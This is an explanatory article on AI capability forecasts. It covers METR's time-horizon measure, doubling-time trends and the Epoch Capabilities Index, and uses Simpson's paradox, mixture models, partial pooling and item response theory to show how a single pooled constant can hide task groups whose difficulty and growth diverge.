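# When one conversion factor hides diverging groups in AI capability forecasts

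## How one constant turns a test result into a forecast

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or on kinds of work where nobody has tested them yet. Most such forecasts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, on the day of the test. To estimate performance on longer tasks, on ordinary paid work or next year, a forecaster has to convert the score, usually with a single number such as a slope, a ratio or a growth rate. This number is a pooled constant when the forecaster estimates it from all tasks, domains or periods together and then applies it to each of them.

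Forecasters mostly convert from short tasks to long tasks, from benchmark scores to real work, and from past growth to future growth. Evaluators have many test tasks that take a person minutes but few that take days, so they estimate performance on the longer tasks from a curve that depends heavily on the shorter ones. Converting benchmark scores to real work can fail even for the leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

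Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, used past growth to forecast the length of software tasks that AI models could complete. In January 2026, the best model on record could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person roughly five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, a newer model had already reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

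### The time horizon

The five hours and 12 hours in Cotra's example are time horizons. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, devised the measure, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it, not how long the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

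METR measures a task's length, *t*, by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them do each task as fast as they can, generally under the same instructions that the AI gets. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody has finished the task, METR generally uses an expert's estimate. The people METR hires are new to the work, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, which can make them much slower. When Kwa and colleagues took a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code.

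Next, an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) attempts each task several times. The original study used about eight attempts per task, and METR later used six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark to match human performance.

METR then fits a curve to that agent's passes and fails:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

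Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. Tasks in large families of similar tasks each get less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit. The odds of failure are (*t*/*h*)^*β*. At *t* = *h* they are one to one, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 0.8, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The 50% is an average over tasks of length *h*, some of which an agent solves every time and others never.

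A horizon for any other success rate *p* takes one line of algebra, which METR sets out in a 2026 review of its own modelling choices:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an agent with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.8, the 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25^1.25, or about 21 minutes, where 0.25 is 1/*p* − 1 and 1.25 is 1/*β*. With the same *h*, a steeper slope of 1 would give 30 minutes, and a slope of 0.6 would give 12. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.77 and 1. The same formula gives this agent a 99% horizon of 23 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons because an accurate figure would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could throw it off.

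One *β* has to fit tasks lasting from seconds to days, so results at one end of the range change the estimate at the other. For METR's review, the reviewer took the data for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success, leaving the results on longer tasks as they were. The edited results were strictly better, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

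### From horizons to a doubling time

A horizon describes one model. To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line through the points:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

Here *d* is the release date in days, *a* is the line's starting level, and *T* is the doubling time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Their estimate of *T* was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The line ran from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, released in 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. That is about 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings.

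We can turn this result into a forecast by counting doublings. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is an increase by a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes about 3.7 years. METR later measured a doubling time of 89 days on models released since 2024, which shortens the forecast to 19 months. Both calculations use the same starting point and target, so the difference of more than two years comes entirely from the doubling time, *T*.

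There is a decent argument that *T* is still the more reliable of METR's two numbers. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well. The points on the logarithmic plot then all shift up by the same amount, and the slope of the line doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of tasks. An easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon.

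METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, carries the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, the error would differ between short and long tasks, and the slope of the trend could change.

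### The task suites and their ceiling

METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task in the suite is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

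Early in 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and so raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had actually completed and timed only five of those 31, and for the rest the length is an estimate. The new suite also changed the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
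| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (first suite's figures for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns are based on largely the same models, and most of the difference between them comes from changed estimates for individual models. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late points make the trend line steeper. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends on both the set of models and the mix of tasks, and the argument that errors cancel holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same.

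By the spring of 2026, the test suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's review found that leaving out the public tasks, a minority of the suite, cut that estimate to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of the model's high scores on a handful of RE-Bench problems. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite.

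METR published a successor measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

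The measurements now extend well past 16 hours, but they are less reliable because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In METR's earlier review, 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR does not test every model. The other widely used single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. Each model gets one capability number *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is an S-shaped function of *α*(*C* − *D*) and is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to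 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still go on the same scale, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and the public index rescales them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 ranks above Astra on software benchmarks alone.

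Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but they use one, *C*, for simplicity. They convert *C* into a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), which accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. For GPT-5, with a *C* of 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes, between METR's figures of 138 minutes on the first suite and 214 on the second. The leading models had been gaining 0.55 units of *C* a year. Combining that pooled rate with the formula's pooled slope of 3.69 gives horizons 7.6 times as long each year.

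### What one constant takes for granted

A single *β* implies that the same proportional increase in task length makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount at every length. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A single doubling time implies that AI improves at the same rate on the tasks in the suite and the tasks in the forecast, and that next year's rate will match the rate in the data.

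Sometimes the constant is estimated on one kind of task and applied to another. For many benchmarks outside its own suite, METR has only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both *h* and *β*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore uses the average slope from METR's software tasks, roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length (about 0.87 in the formula above). As a result, the horizon for such a benchmark depends on how agents perform on software tasks.

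Pooling of this sort can improve predictions. In its review, METR compared a range of curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the best one used the same slope for every model. With plentiful data, separate slopes would describe each model more accurately, but with about 230 tasks they mostly added noise. However, that test pooled across models that had attempted much the same tasks. It did not show how well pooling works when groups of tasks have different slopes or growth rates and the forecast concerns a different mix of those groups.

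## The arithmetic of pooling unlike groups

A pooled success rate is a weighted average of the rates in each group of tasks, where the weight *w* of a group is its share of all the tasks:

$$P = \sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

*P* can change because an AI system got better or worse at some kind of task (a change in *p*) or because the mix of tasks changed (a change in *w*). A forecaster who has only *P* can't tell which happened. Compounding a pooled rate over many steps or months adds another error, because compounding an average gives a different result from averaging the compounded rates.

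### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relation holds within every group but reverses or vanishes when the groups are combined. Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900.

The best-known case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 its graduate school admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues then looked at admissions department by department. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints the counts for the six largest departments, which give these rates:

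| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. Over half of the men had applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) apply the same department weights to both sexes and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Charpentier (2025) recounts in *When Numbers Mislead Us* that Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the properly pooled data showed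 a small bias in favour of women.

Two departments at Berkeley went the other way, but a medical example has no such exceptions. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) gives the figures for 700 kidney-stone patients, 350 on each of two treatments. The first treatment succeeded 83% of the time and the second 78%. But the second did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

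Differences in age can do the same. Charpentier cites figures from the 1980s in which Sweden had a higher overall death rate than Costa Rica, 9.29 per thousand against 8.12, but a lower one at every age. Half of Costa Rica's population was under 20. In 2021 data, Covid-19 was almost twice as deadly in Italy as in China, although patients in every age group were more likely to survive in Italy, according to Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart*.

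The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal can happen only if the group affects the outcome and the two sides of the comparison have different mixes of groups. If the mixes are identical, each group has the same weight on both sides, so a reversal is impossible. The ranges of the group rates must also overlap. *Viewing Simpson's Paradox* (2018) applies this to Berkeley: if the lowest departmental admission rate for women had been above the highest for men, women would have had the higher overall rate whichever departments they applied to. In the six departments above, those rates were 7% and 63%, so a reversal was possible.

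The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which a randomly generated table had at most a 3% chance of showing a reversal. But AI test suites are not random. Evaluators add harder tasks because models have improved, so the mix of tasks changes along with the models.

In an invented example, an old model takes a test of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and its successor takes a revised test of 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones.

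| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% of 80 | 20% of 20 | 76% |
| Successor | 95% of 20 | 40% of 80 | 51% |

The successor is better at both kinds of task but scores 25 points lower because its mix of tasks is harder. On the old mix, it would have scored 84%, compared with the old model's 76%. On the new mix, the old model would have scored 34%, compared with the successor's 51%. The 25-point drop can be split into a gain of 12.5 points from the two improvements, weighted by the average mix of half easy and half hard tasks, and a loss of 37.5 points from the harder mix.

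Few evaluators would compare raw scores across two different tests like this. METR's time horizon avoids the most obvious version of this mistake because the fitted curve adjusts for task length. But it adjusts only for length, so adding harder tasks of the same length still lowers a model's horizon.

Pooling can also distort some measures when the mix of groups stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the odds ratio can be the same in every group but only half as large in the pooled data, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. This affects METR's slope *β*, which measures how the odds of failure grow with task length. In another invented example, two equally common groups of tasks have 50% horizons of 15 minutes and four hours, and *β* is 1 in both, so doubling the length doubles the odds of failure. Pooled success is 50% at one hour and 39% at two hours, so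 the pooled odds of failure grow by a factor of only 1.57. Around one hour, the pooled *β* is therefore about 0.65, lower than in either group.

### Confounding and truly different effects

A gap between pooled and group figures can come from confounding, from effects that really differ between groups, or from both. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, explain the difference with a US job-training programme. Participants earned less than non-participants overall, but they earned more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined more often, so the overall comparison was confounded by group, which affected both who got the training and what they earned. Comparing participants with non-participants within each group removes this confounding.

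Teng and Lin then imagine that within one group the training helps older people but not younger ones. Because the effect now differs by age, no reweighting produces a figure that is right for both ages. An average effect is still valid for a stated mix of people, but it doesn't carry over to another mix.

The invented models show both problems. The successor does better in both groups, so it is better overall on any fixed mix, but the size of its lead depends on the mix. It leads by 8 points on the old mix and 17 on the new one.

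Adjusting for the mix is not always correct, either. Suppose people give harder tasks to a model because it is better. The harder mix is then an effect of the model, and a forecast of how often users' requests will succeed should not adjust for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statistics alone cannot distinguish a variable that confounds a relation from one that transmits it. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about.

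Even the Berkeley case is still partly unresolved for this reason. Bickel and colleagues thought that socialisation and education steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) concludes that the overall outcome could still be unfair, though not because of biased admissions decisions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that the women who applied to engineering schools were better qualified than the men, in which case equal admission rates would hide unequal treatment.

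Groups can also change their membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American college-admission tests between 1992 and 2002, when the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516 but fell among students at every level of high school grades. High schools had become more generous with grades, so the best B students became A students, which lowered the average of both groups. An evaluator who sorts tasks into easy and hard by how current models do on them could be misled in the same way, since tasks change groups as the models improve.

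Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of extra factors, there is a set of probabilities in which the conclusion flips each time the analyst splits the data by one more factor. Finer groups therefore don't always bring the analyst closer to the truth. In their example, one treatment leads by 80% to 60% overall, trails in both groups after the first split (20% to 35% and 89% to 94%), and leads again in all four groups after the second.

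Adjustment has limits in AI evaluation too. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examined the gap between a model's performance on one subgroup and on the whole population, using simulations and real tabular data. For models that ignore group membership, adjusting for the mix of inputs was enough only when the groups differed in their inputs but not in how inputs relate to outcomes, or when the group could be inferred from the inputs.

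### Mixed success rates

Compounding creates errors even when the mix of tasks stays the same. In another invented example, an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so its pooled one-hour rate is 50%. Each longer task is a chain of one-hour tasks from the same half, and the agent must succeed at every one.

| Length of task | Forecast from the pooled 50% | True average | Easy kind | Hard kind |
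|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 41% | 81% | 1% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 33% | 66% | 0.01% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 22% | 43% | almost 0 |

At eight hours, the pooled forecast is too low by a factor of 55. Nearly all the successes come from the easy kind of task, because the agent completes the hard kind about once in 100 million attempts. The true average of 22% is useful to someone who faces the same half-and-half mix, but it is wrong for any particular task, where the chance of success is either 43% or almost zero.

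Among tasks where the agent hasn't yet failed, 90% are easy after one hour and 99% after two. The average chance of failing in a given hour therefore drops from 50% in the first to 18% in the second and 11% in the third, although it is constant within each kind of task. Statisticians call such hidden differences in risk frailty. Calibrating on long tasks doesn't solve the problem. A constant hourly success rate of 82.5% gives the correct 22% at eight hours, but predicts 82.5% success at one hour instead of 50%.

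All of this depends on hard hours clustering in the same tasks. If each hour of a long task is easy or hard at random, independently of the others, the pooled forecast of 0.4% is exactly right. If every eight-hour task has four easy hours and four hard ones, the true rate is 0.007% and the pooled forecast is far too high. So a forecaster needs to know both the share of hard hours and how easy and hard hours combine into tasks, and the second can't be learned from tests on one-hour tasks.

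### Diverging growth

The same thing happens over time when groups improve at different speeds. Suppose two hypothetical domains both start with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and the horizon doubles every four months in one and every 20 months in the other. If a forecaster averages the logarithms of the two horizons, as when fitting one straight trend line to both, the average grows by 0.15 doublings a month, which is a doubling time of 6.7 months.

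After 20 months that pooled trend gives eight hours. The fast domain has actually reached 32 hours and the slow one two, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of four in each direction. After 40 months the factor is 16. (Averaging the two doubling times instead gives 12 months, and a forecast of about three hours after 20 months, which describes neither domain.)

AI can do tasks that take a working month after two and a half years in the fast domain and after more than 12 years in the slow one. The pooled trend predicts about four years, which is a year and a half too late for the fast domain and eight years too early for the slow one.

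Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, raised an early version of this worry about scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. They argued that a scaling law averages over everyone represented in the test data, so it can hide groups for whom performance stays flat or gets worse. Larger test sets tend to include more such groups, so they proposed adding test set size to scaling analyses as a third axis and checking whether a law still holds on data from different communities.

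Diaz and Madaio also argue that groups may disagree about what good output is, and that if they do, reporting one metric separately for each group doesn't help much. Their evidence is indirect. They cite speech recognition that makes more errors for speakers of African-American Language, and larger models that gave less truthful answers on one test. They left it to others to find out whether whole scaling curves differ between groups.

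*AI Cartography* (2026) fitted a scaling law to benchmark results and let the slope vary with the benchmark and with features of the models, such as their architecture. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their average. If the slopes followed a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative. The paper takes this as a sign that a single global law is very imprecise without further controls, which seems right. But the spread alone doesn't show whether the slopes fall into a few distinct groups or vary continuously.

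### Apparent acceleration

Averaging the raw horizons instead of their logarithms produces a different error. In the same two invented domains, the arithmetic mean speeds up although neither domain does:

| Month | Fast domain | Slow domain | Arithmetic mean | Doubling time of the mean at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6.7 months |
| 10 | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.8 months |
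| 20 | 32 hours | 2 hours | 17 hours | 4.2 months |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 4 hours | 514 hours | 4.0 months |

The growth rate of the mean is an average of the two domains' growth rates, weighted by each domain's current share of the total. The fast domain's share starts at one half and reaches 94% by month 20, which pulls the overall rate towards that of the fast domain. The overall rate can only rise, because its rate of change equals the variance of the domains' growth rates (with the same weights), which is never negative. Any arithmetic average of exponentials with different growth rates accelerates, so the acceleration is not evidence that anything new has happened.

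This example doesn't explain why METR's doubling time is shorter for recent models, because METR doesn't take an arithmetic mean of separate domains. The example applies more directly to indexes that add up raw quantities, such as revenue or hours of work done. A formal test for a break in the trend could flag the steepening in such an index just as it would flag a real change.

The illusion has a limit, though, because the mean's doubling time can approach four months but never go below it. If an index grows faster than its fastest component ever did, something really has sped up. Checking this requires data on the components, and anyone with that data can look for acceleration in each one directly.

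### Finding groups without labels

In the examples so far, someone knew which group each task belonged to. Often nobody does, and grouping by the obvious labels can hide the largest differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared subgroups found by an algorithm with subgroups defined by recorded information about patients and images. The AI caught between 10% and 98% of true cases, depending on the discovered group. Among the groups defined by patient records, the largest gap was for Black patients, whose rate was 13 points above average. Accuracy in the discovered groups ranged from 61% to 92%, but part of that range may reflect how common the condition was in each group.

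A mixture model is the standard way to look for hidden groups. It treats the data as coming from *G* groups, each with its own parameters, without specifying which observation belongs where. Suppose an agent makes *m* attempts at each task. The probability of *k* passes is

$$\Pr(k) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \pi_g \binom{m}{k}\, p_g^{\,k}\,(1-p_g)^{m-k}$$

where *π* is a group's share of the tasks and *p* its success rate. Fitting the model means finding the shares and rates that make the observed results most likely.

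The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation, starts with guesses for all of these and uses them to compute the probability that each task belongs to each group. It then re-estimates the shares and rates, counting each task towards each group in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. If the guesses are two equal groups with success rates of 90% and 10%, a task with four passes in six attempts is 81 times as likely to come from the 90% group, so it counts almost entirely towards that group. A task with three passes counts half towards each. The algorithm can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, so analysts run it from several starting points.

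Choosing the number of groups is harder. An extra group never makes the best fit worse, so analysts have to charge for it. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + q\ln n$$

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *q* the number of parameters and *n* the number of tasks. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value. In the mixture above, each extra group adds two parameters, a share and a rate. With METR's 228 tasks, an extra group lowers the value only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 5.4.

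Analysts can also fit the models on some of the tasks and keep the one that best predicts the rest. The textbook likelihood-ratio test is unreliable here because a group with a share of zero can have any success rate without changing the fit, which breaks the test's assumptions. Analysts can instead simulate many datasets from the model with fewer groups and count how often an extra group improves the fit at least as much as it did on the real data.

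Even then, a good fit with two groups doesn't establish that there are two, because a continuous spread of success rates can produce the same results. For example, the earlier invented mixture, half at 90% and half at 10%, has the same mean and variance as a smooth U-shaped spread (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.28). With two attempts per task, both predict no passes on 41% of tasks, one pass on 18% and two on 41%, so no number of tasks could distinguish them.

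The forecasts still diverge. If hourly rates compound, the two groups imply 22% success at eight hours and the smooth spread implies 28%. At 40 hours, the figures are 0.7% and 17.5%. The smooth spread includes some tasks on which the agent almost never fails, and these account for its remaining successes at 40 hours.

More attempts per task could in principle distinguish the two models. With six attempts, the agent would pass two to four times on 11% of tasks under the two-group model and on 21% under the smooth one. But METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the expected number of tasks with two to four passes is three or four under the two-group model and six or seven under the smooth one. Chance alone typically moves either count by about two, so 31 tasks are too few to settle which model is right, and the long-range forecast depends on the answer.

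Finding hidden groups with different trends requires still stronger assumptions. Teng and Lin's DoGR method sorts data into overlapping clusters and fits a regression in each at the same time. It assumes that the data in every cluster follow a bell-shaped distribution, which may not be true.

### The case for pooling

Estimating each group separately from few data gives noisy results, and a forecaster can easily mistake the noise for real differences between groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), researchers fitted a scaling law with five parameters to each subgroup. The estimates often had very large standard deviations, and changed a lot when the researchers slightly altered the fitting method or the choice of data points.

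Fits to a handful of datasets can also look better than they are. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fitted scaling laws for models that make predictions from tables of data, using between one and 20 datasets, and checked each law on a dataset left out of the fit. With log loss, which scores the probabilities a model assigns, eight datasets were enough for the discrepancy on the left-out dataset to fall below the fit's ordinary error. With a measure of how well the model ranks cases, all 20 were needed. A forecaster with three or four benchmarks per domain has far fewer than either number.

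The less the groups differ, the more results a group needs before its own average is a better estimate of its true value than the overall average. Let *τ*² be the variance of the true values between groups, *σ*² the variance of a single result within a group, and *n* the number of results in the group. The group's own average has an expected squared error of *σ*²/*n*. The overall average, if accurately known, has an expected squared error of *τ*². So the overall average is the better estimate whenever *n* is smaller than *σ*²/*τ*².

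Partial pooling avoids having to choose. It estimates each group as a compromise between its own average and the overall average, and the weight on the group's own average is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

As an invented example, suppose that the overall success rate is 50% and that the true rates of different groups have a standard deviation of 20 points, so *τ*² = 0.04. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of about 0.25. In one group the agent has passed four tasks out of five, or 80%. Then *σ*²/*n* is 0.05, *w* is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44, and the estimate is 0.44 × 80% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 63%. If the 80% came from 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 78%. With fewer than about six tasks in this example, the overall average is a better estimate than the group's own rate.

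Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against merging all the patients into one dataset. Researchers should instead weight the effects found in each trial and, if the trials' populations differ, add a random effect for each trial so that the true effect can vary between trials. Such a model partially pools its estimates of the individual trials' effects.

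A forecaster can also pool some parameters across groups and fit others separately for each group. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fits a single scaling law to about 100 public models from different families. The law assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine performance in every family, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those capabilities. The paper uses this law to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, based on their scores on simpler benchmarks. Fitting each family separately would have excluded most of the data behind each prediction.

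Partial pooling also has weaknesses. The weight depends on *τ*², which an analyst has to estimate from the differences between groups, and two or three domains are too few to estimate it well. The method also works best when the true values cluster around the average. If they form two separate clusters, it pulls the estimates for both towards a middle where there are no tasks.

Compounding magnifies the resulting errors. Suppose an agent has passed nine of ten easy tasks in the earlier mixture of 90% and 10% tasks. Partial pooling lowers its estimated success rate only from 90% to 88%, but over eight hours this lowers the forecast from 43% to 36%.

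## Tasks of equal human length and unequal difficulty

METR's results contain something like the invented mixture of easy and hard tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's chance of success had been 50% on every task, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them.

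Human time therefore leaves much of a task's difficulty unexplained. In the first suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks in average AI success. Without the 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, the figure was about 51%, although the slope of the fitted line barely changed.

### Item response theory

The statisticians who reanalysed METR's data used a method from educational testing. A raw exam mark depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. With AI models as the students and tasks as the questions, a common version is

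$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i(\alpha_j - \theta_i)$$

Here *p* is the chance that AI model *j* succeeds at task *i*, *α* is the AI's ability and *θ* is the task's difficulty. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every task has the same discrimination. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same form, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks.

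METR's curve uses a similar model in which difficulty is the logarithm of human time, so two tasks of the same length are equally difficult by assumption. The reanalyses drop that assumption and estimate difficulty from the AIs' results. A task that takes humans ten minutes counts as hard if nearly every AI fails it. An analyst can then check how well human time predicts difficulty.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

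In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian did this for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Their baseline was the curve with one slope for all AIs, which had predicted best in METR's own review. Their first model makes a single change to it. In place of the logarithm of human time, it has a function *f* that converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every AI:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

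The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. It can bend but never go down, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. Their second model also lets tasks of the same length differ:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

*ξ* is a shift in difficulty shared by the tasks in a family, and *ε* is the task's own deviation. Both average zero, and their spreads can change with task length. To get the success rate at a given length, the model averages over the difficulties a new task of that length might have.

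The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, half-hour tasks were barely harder for AIs than two-minute ones.

The second model also accounts for agreement between repeated attempts. Under the baseline's success rates, an AI's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time if they were independent. (This is much higher than the 3% for GPT-5 because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given AI.) The observed figure was 83%. Some of the excess comes from differences in difficulty that aren't reflected in human time, and some is specific to the pairing of AI and task, as when one AI reliably does a task that another of equal ability can't.

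Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts, and the model gives them less weight. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, for example, six attempts would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They measured the errors with four scores, two for the whole success curve and two for the horizons around 50% and 80%. Calculating each score with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons.

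Both models had lower average errors than the baseline in all 12. But most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new 50% horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, all three success curves were nearly identical.

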